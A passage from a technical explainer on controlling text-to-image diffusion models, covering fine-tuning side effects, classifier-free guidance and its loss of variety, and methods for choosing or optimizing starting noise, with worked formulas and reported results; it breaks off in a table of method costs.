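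Zeng and colleagues describe the result as models "lacking controllability" that produce pictures much too similar to the training data. Users who fine-tune to gain control get the cat they wanted but lose some of their ability to specify the rest of the picture.

Preventing it takes a lot of manual work. The people Zeng and colleagues observed cropped, sorted and captioned their training pictures. One made extra copies of some pictures and cropped them to the clothing, to give a character's costume more weight in training. Software can write the captions, but people had to correct them because only they knew which features mattered. During training they could watch little more than the loss, a number that measures the error on the training pictures. A falling loss doesn't show whether the model can picture the cat anywhere but on the sofa, so they tested the resulting versions with various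 prompts and picked the best by eye.

IntentTuner is meant to automate some of this work. The user states which features the model should keep (such as a character's costume), which should remain changeable (its weapons) and which it should drop (a watermark). The program prepares the pictures and captions accordingly, then checks how well the model reproduces the features to keep and how well it can still vary the changeable ones. The second check detects overfitting, since a model that copied its training pictures exactly would do very well on the first. In user studies, the program required less effort and produced better models than a common fine-tuning tool.

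### Damage to the original model

Overfitting spoils pictures of the new subject, and fine-tuning can also spoil pictures of everything else. Ruiz, Li and colleagues, who introduced DreamBooth, found that a model trained on one dog may start to draw that dog when the prompt asks only for a dog. Preference tuning, which uses far more pictures, can also make the results from different seeds less varied.

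An obvious precaution is to mix some of the original training pictures into the new ones. But the developer may not have published them, and the European Open Source AI Index found no list of data sources for FLUX.2 [dev]. DreamBooth gets around this by having the original model produce the substitutes. Before training, it makes a set of pictures from a plain prompt such as "a cat". The training then minimizes

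error on the user's photographs + λ · error on the model's own earlier pictures

where λ sets how much the second part matters. The photographs pull the new word towards one cat, while the second part penalizes the model for changing what it draws for "a cat". This protects cats in general, but nothing in the formula directly protects castles.

Damage is much less serious with a small adapter because the original weights are unchanged. Setting a LoRA's multiplier to zero restores the original model exactly. But while the LoRA is on, it can overfit and crowd out other content, just as full fine-tuning can. Textual Inversion is the safest of these methods because a prompt without the new word produces the same image as before.

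### A separate run for each wish

A LoRA trained on a cat won't help if next month's card needs a rabbit. Each new subject or style requires more pictures and another training run. A user can load two LoRAs together, but their corrections are added to the same weight tables and may interfere, so an image made with a cat LoRA and a watercolor LoRA might not match the cat or the style.

ControlNet largely avoids this problem because it learns a type of input rather than a particular picture. Once someone has trained a version that follows sketches, anybody with the same base model can draw five ovals in a basket and get five kittens in roughly those places. One training run can serve thousands of users, and Zhang, Rao and Agrawala showed that the run can be modest. When they asked 12 people to tell pictures made with their depth-map version from those of an official model trained on over 12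 million pictures, the answers were close to guessing. A sketch alone would not determine which kittens are ginger, though, because a layout doesn't specify colors.

Even a shared add-on needs replacing when its base model is replaced. Gandikota and Bau found that add-ons for SDXL worked on distilled versions of SDXL, but those models have the same basic design. FLUX has a different design, and its layers don't match the tables that an SDXL add-on was made to correct. Developers have begun to build such controls into the models. FLUX 3 Image Klein, for instance, lets users draw boxes to show where things should go.

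### A trained style with a dial

A training run doesn't have to fix how strong its effect will be. SteeringDiffusion keeps the generator frozen and trains a small add-on for a style, which the user can then turn up or down for every picture. The add-on first reduces the prompt to a short list of numbers, q. From q it computes a scaling γ and a shift β, and uses them to adjust the activations a inside some of the network's layers:

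a′ = a + s · f(σ) · [γ(q) · â + β(q)]

Here â is a standardized copy of the activations, and s controls the strength of the addition. The factor f(σ) is small at high noise levels and grows towards the end of sampling, so most of the change comes after the layout has formed. At s = 0 nothing is added, and the picture is the same as the frozen model's.

Wu and Summa trained the add-on and a LoRA of similar size for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the same Art Nouveau pictures. They then compared the two at settings that kept about the same amount of the original picture. "Content kept" is the CLIP similarity to the unmodified model's picture, and "style gained" is the increase in CLIP similarity to real examples of the style.

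| Content kept (SteeringDiffusion / LoRA) | Style gained, SteeringDiffusion | Style gained, LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.974 / 0.972 | 0.0125 | 0.0094 |
| 0.931 / 0.930 | 0.0240 | 0.0170 |
| 0.867 / 0.877 | 0.0449 | 0.0249 |

SteeringDiffusion added 33%, 41% and 80% more style. The 80% figure slightly overstates its advantage, because its pictures had also moved further from the originals. All the gains are small in absolute terms, and CLIP's measure of style may not match human judgment.

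Wu and Summa's results show that a LoRA's multiplier can also adjust style strength at moderate settings, although they write that LoRA has no comparable dial. The three LoRA rows show one trained LoRA with its multiplier at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and the style increases each time. But between 0.75 and 1, the LoRA suddenly lost much of the original content, and at 1.5 the style no longer increased with the multiplier. SteeringDiffusion's style rose steadily over the whole tested range for all four styles they tried. A LoRA user who stays at moderate strengths may not notice much difference between the two methods.

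Turning up the dial, s, can also make the picture follow the prompt less closely. On SDXL, raising s from 0.5 to 1.5 for the Japanese ukiyo-e style increased the style gained from 0.017 to 0.049 but lowered the CLIP similarity between picture and prompt from 0.288 to 0.265. For Art Nouveau, the similarity was 0.289 at both settings. The user can choose a different setting for each picture, but each new style requires another training run.

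## The guidance scale

A user who asks for a cherry tree in winter and gets spring blossoms can try turning up the guidance scale, w. This doesn't change the model's weights, and it takes effect with the next picture. But at high settings, different seeds tend to give similar pictures, often with unnaturally strong colors.

### Two predictions at every step

The method behind the scale is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced with a small change to training. For a random share of the training pictures, commonly 10–20%, the developer leaves out the caption, so one network learns to remove noise both with a prompt and without one. During generation the program runs the network twice at each step and combines the two velocities:

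v_w = v(x, σ, ∅) + w · [v(x, σ, c) − v(x, σ, ∅)]

Here ∅ stands for an empty prompt. At w = 0 the prompt has no effect, and at w = 1 the result is the ordinary prediction with the prompt. Above 1 the formula extrapolates beyond that prediction. If one entry of the velocity is −1 without the prompt and −1.5 with it, w = 3 gives −1 + 3 · (−0.5) = −2.5. Some users replace the empty prompt with a "negative prompt" that lists things they don't want, and the formula then pushes the picture away from those things.

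Ho and Salimans write the mixture as (1 + w) times the prediction with the prompt minus w times the prediction without it. Their w is therefore one less than the scale in the formula above, so a scale of 7.5 corresponds to w = 6.5. Papers use both conventions, so readers need to know which value stands for no extra guidance to interpret a setting.

An earlier method, classifier guidance, used a separate classifier to push each step towards pictures that fit the wanted label. Classifier-free guidance gets a similar push from Bayes' rule:

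log p(x|c) − log p(x) = log p(c|x) − log p(c)

The left side compares how probable a picture is with the prompt and without it. It is large for pictures from which the prompt would be easy to guess, and the difference between the network's two predictions points towards such pictures. Multiplying that difference by w looks like a way to sample from the density

p(x|c)^w · p(x)^(1−w)

scaled so that the total probability is 1.

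Suppose x measures how snowy a picture is. Pictures in general follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and pictures for the cherry-tree prompt follow one with mean 1 and variance 0.5. Apart from constants, the logarithm of the density is

−w(x − 1)² − (1 − w)x²/2 = −½(w + 1)x² + 2wx + constant

This is another bell curve, with mean 2w/(w + 1) and variance 1/(w + 1). At w = 1 the mean is 1 and the variance is 0.5, as they should be. At w = 3 they are 1.5 and 0.25, and at w = 7.5 they are 1.76 and 0.12. As w increases, the pictures get snowier and more alike. At w = 7.5, about 99% of them have more snow than the average picture at w = 1.

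### What the sampler really produces

Guided sampling doesn't draw from exactly this density. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024) prove this in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, using cases simple enough to solve. Guidance combines the two predictions at every noise level. Combining two distributions after adding noise to them gives a different result from combining them before, so the guided steps don't follow a path back to the intended density.

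One of their cases has two bell curves whose variances are in the same 2:1 ratio as in the snow example, but with equal means. The same kind of calculation for the snow example gives these means, with the variances in brackets:

| w | Intended density | Deterministic sampler | Stochastic sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 (0.50) | 1.00 (0.50) | 1.00 (0.50) |
| 3 | 1.50 (0.25) | 2.00 (0.13) | 1.75 (0.19) |
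| 7.5 | 1.76 (0.12) | 2.40 (0.006) | 1.99 (0.07) |

At w = 7.5, the deterministic sampler's average picture is snowier than about 98% of the unguided ones, and almost no variation is left. In theory, the two samplers produce the same distribution of pictures only without guidance, so switching the sampler can change the effect of a given w.

This may exaggerate the problem for real pictures, which have far more than one dimension. Pavasovic, Verbeek and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding Classifier-Free Guidance* that guidance reproduces the intended distribution when the dimension is high enough, and they treat the overshoot and lost variance as effects of finite dimension. Trained models don't seem to get the full benefit, though. In *Perception–Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling*, Metzer, Elad and colleagues (2026) estimated how much alignment the intended density would give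 for a certain departure from the unguided pictures. When DiT-XL/2 generated pictures of zebras, the guided sampler gave less alignment than this estimate for the same departure, at every scale they tested.

### Alignment, quality and variety

Metzer and colleagues also prove that even ideal guidance has diminishing returns. They measure alignment as the average of log p(c|x), computed from the model's own two predictions. The cost is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the guided pictures and the unguided ones for the same prompt. For the intended density, the price of a little more alignment is

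extra cost / extra alignment = w − 1

In the snow example, raising w from 1 to 3 improves alignment by 0.50 units, with a penalty of 0.35. Raising it from 3 to 7.5 improves alignment by only 0.16 more and adds 0.58 to the penalty.

In the theorem, "cost" means distance from what the model does without guidance. Some distance is welcome, because unguided output is often poor. Bradley and Nakkiran note that even large models tend to give incoherent pictures that don't fit the prompt at w = 1, for reasons nobody fully understands. The alignment measure relies on what the model has learned about the prompt, even when that is wrong. If a model wrongly connects "two grey kittens" with pictures of one, more guidance could make it produce one kitten more consistently.

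In practice, quality first rises with w and then falls. The best-measured cases come from ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into classes, which lets researchers compare generated pictures with real ones of the same class. *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality* (Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues, 2024) reports that EDM2-XXL, a large ImageNet model, had its best FID at w = 1.2. A similar measure that uses DINOv2 features was best at w = 1.7.

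A higher guidance scale makes the generated pictures look more typical, but they cover less of the range of real pictures. Two common scores measure these effects: precision, the share of generated pictures that resemble real ones, and recall, the share of real pictures that the generated ones come close to. *CADS* (Sadat, Buhmann and colleagues, 2023) lists a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 0.57 for DiT-XL/2 at w = 1.5, and a precision of 0.92 and a recall of 0.32 at w = 5. The two pairs of scores come from separate comparisons, so the size of the change is approximate.

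Text-to-image models usually run at higher guidance scales than ImageNet models. A recommended value for FLUX.2 Klein-base 4B, for example, is 6.25. Metzer and colleagues made pictures with this model at scales from 1 to 13. At w = 1, the pictures for each prompt varied widely in layout, light, pose and style. By 6.25, every picture of a corgi in space showed the dog riding a bicycle in the same pose with a galaxy behind it, and only the lighting and the bicycle varied. The pictures of houses still varied in building and framing at scales up to 13.

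A single recommended value therefore has very different effects on different prompts. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, alignment improved with a smaller trade-off for unusual prompts such as "a dog in space" than for ordinary ones such as "a dog". Metzer and colleagues suggest that an unusual scene leaves more room for improvement. The pattern didn't hold across models, so users still have to try several settings to find a good one.

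As variety falls, the pictures also shift toward one version of a scene. In *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) looked for prompts for which FLUX Klein 9B produced two versions almost equally often at w = 1, such as an animal facing left or right. They generated pictures from the same 512 starting noises at each scale and used a vision-language model to sort the pictures by version. One version's share grew as w rose.

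Their theory predicts that the version the model draws from all-zero starting noise will dominate at high guidance scales. All-zero noise gave badly distorted pictures with some prompts, so they instead used ordinary noise with only the coarse patterns removed, and the results matched the prediction. Some pictures still showed the other version even at high scales, which also agrees with the theory. A user who wants the animal to face the other way may therefore still get that picture at a high scale, but will need to try more seeds.

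Strong colors are a partly separate problem. In *A Practical Investigation of Spatially-Controlled Image Generation with Transformers*, Xia, Hanspal and colleagues (2025) removed them with projected guidance, which drops the part of the guidance term that only amplifies the predicted picture and keeps the part at right angles to that picture. Metzer and colleagues found that a method of this type also gave both FLUX.2 models they tested more alignment for the same downside.

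### Guidance in the middle steps only

Most of the damage to variety happens early. At σ = 1 the network can predict only averages:

v(x, 1, c) − v(x, 1, ∅) = average of all pictures − average of pictures that fit the prompt

The starting noise doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so a high w gives every seed the same large push towards the prompt's average picture.

Jin, Shi and Gu (2025), in *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models*, study guidance in a model where a prompt allows several kinds of picture. In the early steps, guidance moves most latents into regions that lead to the most common kind. In the middle steps, the latents separate into the different kinds, and guidance speeds this up without changing which kind each one becomes. In the last steps, it makes pictures of the same kind more alike. In their experiments on trained models, strong early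 guidance likewise reduced overall variety, and strong late guidance reduced variation in fine detail.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues had already proposed the obvious remedy, which is to switch guidance on late and off early:

w(σ) = w if σ_lo < σ ≤ σ_hi, and 1 otherwise

Outside the interval, the model still uses the prompt, but without amplifying its effect. The program can also skip the run with the empty prompt at those steps, which saves time.

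With EDM2-XXL, using guidance in only 6 of the 32 steps improved the best FID from 1.81 to 1.40. The best w rose from 1.2 to 2.0, since a higher scale does less harm inside the interval. The improvement in FID came mostly from better recall, with little change in precision. The interval was chosen by searching for the best FID, so the method had two more settings to tune than ordinary guidance. But results also improved for a smaller EDM2 model and for DiT-XL/2, and the best interval for the smaller model stayed the same when the number of steps was halved or doubled.

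There is much less evidence for text prompts. For SDXL, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues chose the interval by eye, guided half of the 32 steps and set w to 16. On a noise scale from 0 to 1, the interval runs from about 0.84 down to 0.22. The pictures kept more of their variety and had more natural colors than with ordinary guidance at a high scale, and generation was over 20% faster. Starting guidance too late made the compositions needlessly complicated. No one checked whether these pictures had the right number of objects. Because the early steps settle much of the layout, weaker guidance there might make it harder to get the right number of objects in the right places.

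### Fading noise in the prompt encoding

CADS, short for Condition-Annealed Diffusion Sampler, leaves w high and weakens the prompt itself at the beginning. In each step the program replaces the prompt encoding c with a noisy version:

ĉ = √γ · c + s · √(1 − γ) · n

Here n is Gaussian noise, s sets its strength, and γ depends on the sampling time t, which runs from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. γ is 0 until t falls to a first threshold, then rises linearly to 1 at a second threshold and stays there. With thresholds of 0.9 and 0.6, the model receives pure noise instead of the prompt until t = 0.9. At t = 0.75, γ is 0.5 and the prompt encoding is at 71% of its normal strength. From t = 0.6 on, the model receives the exact prompt. The program usually also rescales ĉ to the original mean and spread, which keeps the sampler from diverging but slightly reduces variety.

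CADS adds randomness to the prompt encoding, which ordinarily has none. Different seeds are therefore guided differently at first, but the real prompt guides all of them before the details form.

Sadat and colleagues tried it on Stable Diffusion at w = 9:

| Measure | Ordinary sampling | CADS |
|---|---|---|
| Vendi score | 4.80 | 6.41 |
| Recall | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Precision | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| CLIPScore (bare cosine) | 0.31 | 0.31 |

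Variety clearly rose, and precision fell slightly. The unchanged CLIPScore suggests that the images still matched the main subject of the prompt, but CLIP is too insensitive to counts and relations to rule out losses there. CADS increased variety much more in a model that generated people in given poses and was trained on only about 10,000 pictures. Without CADS, that model produced nearly the same picture for every seed, with a Vendi score of 1.04. CADS raised the score to 2.31.

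A simpler method is to multiply w by γ, so that the scale itself starts at zero and grows. On ImageNet at w = 5, this raised recall from 0.32 to 0.39, while CADS raised it to 0.62, a difference Sadat and colleagues attribute to the randomness CADS adds. The weaker result doesn't count against interval guidance, because the growing scale leaves the prompt out completely at first and reaches full strength at the end, where Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found guidance largely unnecessary. On DiT-XL/2, at the larger of two picture sizes, interval guidance and CADS performed almost equally well, lowering FID from 3.04 to 2.40 and 2.31 respectively.

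CADS needs careful tuning because too little noise barely changes the images and too much spoils them. It also generates each image independently, unlike methods that push the images in a batch apart, so two seeds can still give the same result.

### Why there is no temperature setting

Language models have a more direct control over randomness, the temperature T. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token. The program running the model then raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at T = 0.5, and 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at T = 2. Raising the temperature therefore makes the output more varied and less predictable.

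At each step, a diffusion model supplies a direction rather than a list of possible pictures with their probabilities. This direction is equivalent to the score, which is the slope of the log-density of noisy pictures. Dividing the score by T gives the slope of log p^(1/T), where p is the density of noisy pictures at that step. As with guidance, this is not equivalent to applying the temperature to the distribution of clean pictures, because adding noise to a sharpened distribution is not the same as sharpening a noisy one.

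A temperature T of 0.5 should reduce the variance of a bell curve from 1 to 0.5. Adding noise with variance 9 brings these variances to 10 and 9.5, so the score should grow by a factor of only 10/9.5, or about 1.05. Dividing the score by T would double it. Ho and Salimans report that early attempts to scale the score or reduce the noise added during sampling gave blurry, low-quality pictures.

Xia and colleagues tested a version that corrects the factor at each noise level, using a correction that would be exact if pictures followed a bell curve. They used a flow model, SiT-XL/2, to make ImageNet pictures that had to match an edge map or a depth map. Lowering the temperature made the pictures match the edge maps slightly better and the depth maps no better, and it reduced quality. They found no meaningful benefit for diffusion and flow models. They also found that excluding unlikely options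 improved both quality and matching in a model that chooses pieces of a picture from an explicit list of probabilities.

One reason may be that temperature only makes the existing direction stronger or weaker, while guidance changes the direction according to the prompt. The experiment aimed to make pictures more faithful and used one model without text prompts, so it doesn't show how a high temperature would affect variety. Simply enlarging the starting noise is not a good substitute. When Pfrommer and colleagues tried it on FLUX Klein, the pictures had serious artifacts.

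### Few-step models and built-in guidance

Guidance nearly doubles the computation in every step it applies to. Developers can avoid the extra computation by training a student network to predict the combined velocity v_w in a single run of the network. If the student receives w as an input, the user can still adjust w within the range used in training. If training used a single value, the guidance is fixed at that value.

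Applying the formula on top of such a model is risky. The student's prediction already includes guidance, so extrapolating from it would exaggerate the prompt's effect a second time, and the student may never have learned what to predict for an empty prompt. You can't tell from a setting's name whether it controls a trained input or the original formula. Cloudflare's guidance setting for FLUX.2 [flex], for instance, could control either.

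Few-step models give users even less room to adjust the guidance scale. They often learn from a guided teacher, so a user who wants the variety of a low scale can't always recover the teacher's unguided predictions. Gandikota and Bau got their best results with a nearly unguided first step, which is consistent with the harm early guidance does elsewhere, but they had to use the slow model for that step.

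Interval guidance also becomes crude with four steps, because the program can only turn guidance on or off for whole steps. CADS doesn't depend on w, so it could in principle work on a model with fixed guidance. But its noise would have to fade within a step or two, and Sadat and colleagues didn't use any distilled models in their main experiments.

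## Choosing and changing the starting noise

The starting noise largely determines where the cat sits and how dark the room is, even at a well-chosen guidance scale. Someone who runs a model on their own computer can replace that noise without changing the weights. They can pick it from a large collection, alter the noise that produced a picture they already like, or have a program compute several noises that lead to different pictures.

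### Why noise affects layout and style

An ideal network's first estimate of the picture is m, the average of all pictures that fit the prompt. Without extra guidance, the first denoising step then gives

x(σ′) = σ′ · x(1) + (1 − σ′) · m

At σ′ = 0.9, the latent is 90% starting noise and 10% average picture. The average is the same for every seed, so only the noise differs.

The network can't distinguish patterns in the latent that belong to a picture from patterns that occur in the noise by chance. If the noise contains a faint bright patch on the left, pictures with something bright on the left fit the latent slightly better than others. The next prediction therefore shifts towards those pictures, and later steps strengthen the effect.

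Coarse patterns matter most for layout. Harrington and colleagues point out that natural pictures have more power at low frequencies (broad areas of light and color) than at high ones (fine detail). The usual starting noise, white noise, has equal power at all frequencies. Under heavy noise, only the coarse structure of a picture stands out, so the network forms that structure first.

### Seeds with recurring effects

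*Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024), whose classifier could identify a seed from its pictures, also looked for visible traits that recur across prompts. In Stable Diffusion 2.0, some seeds tended to give grayscale pictures. Others added a border, often bars at the top and bottom, and seed 50 sometimes added a photo frame. In SDXL Turbo, some seeds often put a white sky across the top. An object's size and apparent distance also depended on the seed, and changed little between the prompts "a pale bowl" and "a round bowl".

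Some seeds caused defects. In one test, a related model used the prompt "clear background" to fill in a masked part of a photograph. Unwanted lettering covered, on average, about 6% of the masked area with the worst seed and 0.5% with the best.

The seeds also differed in FID, from 21.60 for the best to 31.97 for the worst in Stable Diffusion 2.0. The ranking was largely the same on a second set of prompts. Few seeds are at these extremes, so the choice of seed matters less than the gap suggests. Compared with a random mixture of seeds, using only 65 "golden" seeds that did well on both FID and the reward model HPSv2 improved FID from 19.33 to 19.05 and HPSv2 from 0.250 to 0.257. The random mixture's FID was already better than the best single seed's on other prompts, perhaps because pictures from one seed share traits that make the whole collection less varied.

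Choosing four seeds with different styles or layouts didn't help much either. The average similarity between layouts fell from 0.97 to 0.96 in Stable Diffusion 2.0 and stayed at 0.99 in SDXL Turbo. A list of good seeds applies to only one model, and the same seed gives a different noise array if the user changes the picture's size.

### Picking noise to suit a goal

Vafa and colleagues found that letting people choose seeds made no measurable difference, probably because people can't tell from a seed's number what picture it will produce. *The Silent Assistant* (2024) introduced NoiseQuery, a method that makes starting noises searchable. It first draws many noises, for example 100,000, and generates a picture from each without a prompt, so that the picture depends only on the noise. It then stores features of each picture, such as its CLIP vector, brightness, contrast or sharpness.

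Suppose a user wants a dark picture of a castle. The program expresses "dark" or "castle" as the same kind of feature and picks the best match:

ε* = the noise εᵢ in the library with the highest S(Fᵢ, F)

Fᵢ stands for the features of the picture from noise i, F stands for the features the user wants, and S measures how well they match. The model then generates a picture from ε* and the user's prompt. To combine two goals, the program can shortlist noises by one goal and choose among them by the other.

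This only works if a noise has similar effects with and without a prompt, as *The Silent Assistant* reports it does. The paper also reports that the same noise gives similar pictures in models with different architectures, so models whose latents have the same shape could share a library.

The method may be most useful for properties that words control poorly. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, asking for a percentage of color saturation had almost no effect. A program could instead look up noise whose unprompted picture has roughly the right saturation. But the method can't make the model draw things beyond the model's ability, and it is too coarse to make a picture follow an exact outline. The formula also always returns the same noise for the same goal. A user who wants four different dark castles would have to take the four best matches, which may resemble each other.

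### Varying a picture by a chosen amount

A user who likes a picture may want to see others close to it. With a deterministic sampler, the picture's seed gives its starting noise x. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CCS*, mix this with fresh random noise Δ:

x′ = a · x + b · Δ

The mixture should have the same spread as ordinary starting noise, in which every entry has a variance of 1. Since x and Δ are independent, their variances add, and each entry of x′ has a variance of a² + b². With a = 0.9 and b = 0.436, this is 0.81 + 0.19 = 1. If the program added the same amount of fresh noise without shrinking x, the variance would be 1.19 and the standard deviation would be about 9% too large. Averaging the two noises equally, with a = b = 0.5, would give a variance of 0.5 and a standard deviation about 29% too small.

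A few percent is a large deviation for an array with many entries, because the random differences nearly cancel out. For 50,000 entries, the squared length stays within 2.5% of its normal value more than 99.9% of the time. An array that is 9% too large is therefore unlike anything the model ordinarily starts from, and Song and colleagues found that adding noise in this way produced very noisy pictures.

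In this method, the user sets a single angle, C₀, and the program sets the weights to a ≈ cos C₀ and b ≈ sin C₀, so a² + b² is always about 1. An angle of 0° gives the original picture, 26° gives the weights in the example, and 90° gives unrelated noise.

Song and colleagues tested whether the picture changes in proportion to the noise. They made 24 variations of each original at each of eight angles up to about 52°. The average pixel distance from the original rose almost linearly with sin C₀. R², which is 1 for a perfectly linear fit, was 0.995 and 0.988 for two models that work directly on pixels, and 0.959 and 0.947 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on two sets of pictures.

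But the slope differed from picture to picture, so the same angle can change one picture much more than another. If the user asks for a particular distance, the program has to find the angle by trial. It generates a batch, measures the average distance, and raises or lowers the angle until the average is close enough to the requested distance.

To compare CCS with other methods, Song and colleagues made 120 variations of each of 50 face photographs, with every method set to the same average distance. A photograph has no seed, so they estimated its noise by running the sampler backwards. With a pixel model, the CCS pictures scored 66.8 on an automatic quality measure, while simply adding noise gave 45.9. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, the scores were much closer, at 49.7 and 48.9. The requested change was smaller in that test, so the added noise was less likely to harm quality.

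The angle controls how much the picture changes, but the direction of the change is random. The designer who wanted to vary a cloud's shape but keep the drawing style couldn't specify that with CCS. The amount of change is also measured in pixels, so moving a cat slightly to the left may count as a bigger change than changing its expression.

### Optimizing a set of noises

CCS is useful once a picture is nearly right. If four seeds have given four nearly identical cats, the user needs noises that lead further apart. Harrington and colleagues start with four random noises, generate the pictures, and calculate how a small change to each entry of the noises would affect a score for the whole set. The program adjusts the noises accordingly and repeats the process, while the model stays frozen. It minimizes the loss

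L = −λ_q · Q − λ_div · D + λ_reg · P

Q is the average quality of the pictures according to a reward model, D is the variety of the set, P is a penalty that keeps the noises plausible, and the three λs set how much each term counts. For a single noise x with d entries, the penalty is

½|x|² − (d − 1) · log|x|

and P is the average over the set. The penalty is smallest when the length |x| is √(d − 1), which is about 128 for an array of 16,384 entries. This keeps the noises at their usual length but doesn't ensure that they look random. An array in which every entry is 1 also has a length of 128, so the penalty would hardly object to it.

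The simplest choice for D is the average distance between pictures, but the program can raise that by making one picture very different and leaving the other three alike. The main experiments therefore used

D = log det(I + K)

where K is a table of the similarities between the pictures' DINOv2 features and I is the identity matrix. For four pictures, D reaches its maximum when every pair has a similarity of 0.

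The noise changed mostly in the lowest third of the frequencies, which fits the idea that coarse patterns determine the layout. This suggested starting from noise with stronger coarse patterns, which takes less computation. To make this "pink noise", the program multiplies the amplitude at each frequency f by f^(−α/2) and rescales the array to a variance of 1. With α = 0.2, a pattern at one tenth the frequency of another becomes about 26% stronger relative to it. Higher values of α gave more variety but also patchy artifacts.

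Harrington and colleagues tested white and pink noise, with and without optimization, on the 553 prompts of GenEval:

| Model and starting noise | DreamSim distance | Vendi score (maximum 4) | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL-Turbo, white | 0.262 | 2.00 | 0.284 |
| SDXL-Turbo, pink | 0.296 | 2.14 | 0.285 |
| SDXL-Turbo, white, optimized | 0.457 | 4.00 | 0.292 |
| SDXL-Turbo, pink, optimized | 0.474 | 4.00 | 0.288 |
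| FLUX.1 schnell, white | 0.307 | 2.01 | 0.304 |
| FLUX.1 schnell, pink | 0.362 | 2.21 | 0.297 |
| FLUX.1 schnell, white, optimized | 0.446 | 2.75 | 0.293 |
| FLUX.1 schnell, pink, optimized | 0.495 | 3.04 | 0.279 |

Optimizing white noise raised the DreamSim distance by 74% on SDXL-Turbo. On FLUX.1 schnell, the distance rose by 45%, with a small loss of quality.

The perfect Vendi scores are weak evidence of visible diversity because the Vendi score here uses the same table K as the objective D, and both reach their maximum under the same condition. A score of 4.00 shows that the optimization succeeded, but it doesn't show that a person would see four wholly different pictures. HPSv2 has a similar problem on SDXL-Turbo because the program was also optimizing HPSv2. In another run on the same model with a different reward, PickScore, which was not part of the objective, fell slightly from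 0.224 to 0.219.

DreamSim is a better test of variety, but it isn't fully independent either, because the version used here was built on DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2. The best evidence comes from people, who judged optimized sets from SDXL-Turbo more varied than ordinary ones in 89% of comparisons. The comparisons used only simple prompts for single objects, and people were asked only about variety, so the result doesn't show whether the pictures became worse.

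The choice of the measure D matters because an optimizer will exploit any weakness in it. When D was DreamSim distance, the optimizer sometimes just blurred a picture. A measure based on color led to plain backgrounds in different colors. With LPIPS, an object missing from the first picture, such as a surfboard, stayed missing.

### Can optimization narrow the choice of noise?

Li, Liu and Kawaguchi (2026) argue in *Initialization is Half the Battle* that deterministic optimization can defeat its own purpose. If every update moves the noise towards a lower loss, many starting points may end up in the same low-loss region. Their method, DivIn, adds fresh randomness to each update.

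DivIn looks for noises on which the prompt has a weaker initial pull. It measures this pull as

U(x) = |x̂₀(x, c) − x̂₀(x, ∅)|

which is the distance between the network's first estimates of the finished picture with and without the prompt. An ideal network would give the same U for every noise at σ = 1, so the method depends on real models departing from that ideal. Each update is

x_new = x − η · (τ · ∇U(x) + x) + √(2η) · ξ

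where ξ is fresh Gaussian noise, η is the step size and τ sets how strongly the update favors a low U. Without the U term, this is (1 − η) · x + √(2η) · ξ, almost the same mixture as in CCS. At η = 0.05 the weights are 0.95 and 0.316, and their squares add up to 1.0025.

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, one update raised recall from 0.503 to 0.569 and lowered precision only from 0.833 to 0.825. The gain was small on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, where the Vendi score for four pictures rose from 1.80 to 1.86.

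Li and colleagues tested their objection on SAIL, a deterministic method that other researchers designed to stop models from copying their training pictures. As SAIL's updates continued, the noises shrank below their normal length and the pictures developed artifacts. At the strictest setting, FID rose to 27.1, compared with 16.7 for ordinary sampling, though recall was higher than with ordinary sampling at every SAIL setting. The experiment therefore shows that deterministic optimization can damage quality, but not that it gives less variety than ordinary sampling. Randomness did add variety, since DivIn's recall fell to 0.541 without it, which was still above the 0.503 for ordinary sampling.

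The objection applies less directly to the method of Harrington and colleagues, which Li and colleagues did not test. Its penalty keeps the noises near their normal length, and its loss pushes the four pictures in a set apart, so the pictures are unlikely to end up the same. But different runs could still produce similar sets. If every run ended with one photograph, one drawing, one dark picture and one pale one, each user would get a varied set that was much the same as everyone else's. The published scores compare pictures within a set, so they don't measure similarity between sets.

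Shi and colleagues offer a partial answer with MoNO, which replaces the penalty with strict limits on how the noise can change. MoNO divides the noise into a coarse part, u, and a fine part that it leaves alone. It then rotates the coarse part:

u_new = cos φ · u + sin φ · h

Here h has the same length as u, is perpendicular to it, and points in the direction that most reduces the loss. Because cos² φ + sin² φ = 1, the update can't change the length of u. The formula is the same as in CCS, except that the direction is calculated instead of random. At the recommended setting, u covers only about 3.5% of the frequencies, so most of the original randomness remains.

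MoNO makes one picture at a time and rotates each new starting noise so that the picture's DINOv2 features overlap less with those of the earlier pictures. On FLUX.2 [klein] 4B, four rotations of 20° per picture raised the average DreamSim distance from 0.178 to 0.453, while the HPSv2 score fell from 0.313 to 0.294. A single rotation of 30° gave a DreamSim distance of 0.330 and an HPSv2 score of 0.303.

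The limit on frequencies mattered more than the fixed length. Without the limit, HPSv2 fell to 0.255 and the pictures had distorted structures, even though the noise kept its normal length. Without the fixed length, HPSv2 was 0.290, close to the full method's 0.294. A penalty on length alone may therefore give little protection when the updates are large. MoNO doesn't fully resolve the worry about similar sets, because it deterministically moves the patterns that control the layout.

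The same experiments included CADS, which adds noise to the prompt encoding. It raised the DreamSim distance on this four-step model to 0.413, so it can work with very few steps, but it lowered CLIPScore from 0.338 to 0.323, while MoNO lowered it only to 0.332. Shi and colleagues also ran the method of Harrington and colleagues and got a distance of only 0.191, but they stopped it after four iterations, and its developers had used 80 to 150 in their main tests. The comparison shows that MoNO works faster, but not which method eventually gives more variety.

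### What the methods cost

The times in this table are for A100 GPUs.

| Method | Preparation | Extra work per request |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended seeds | Thousands of test pictures per seed, for each model | None |
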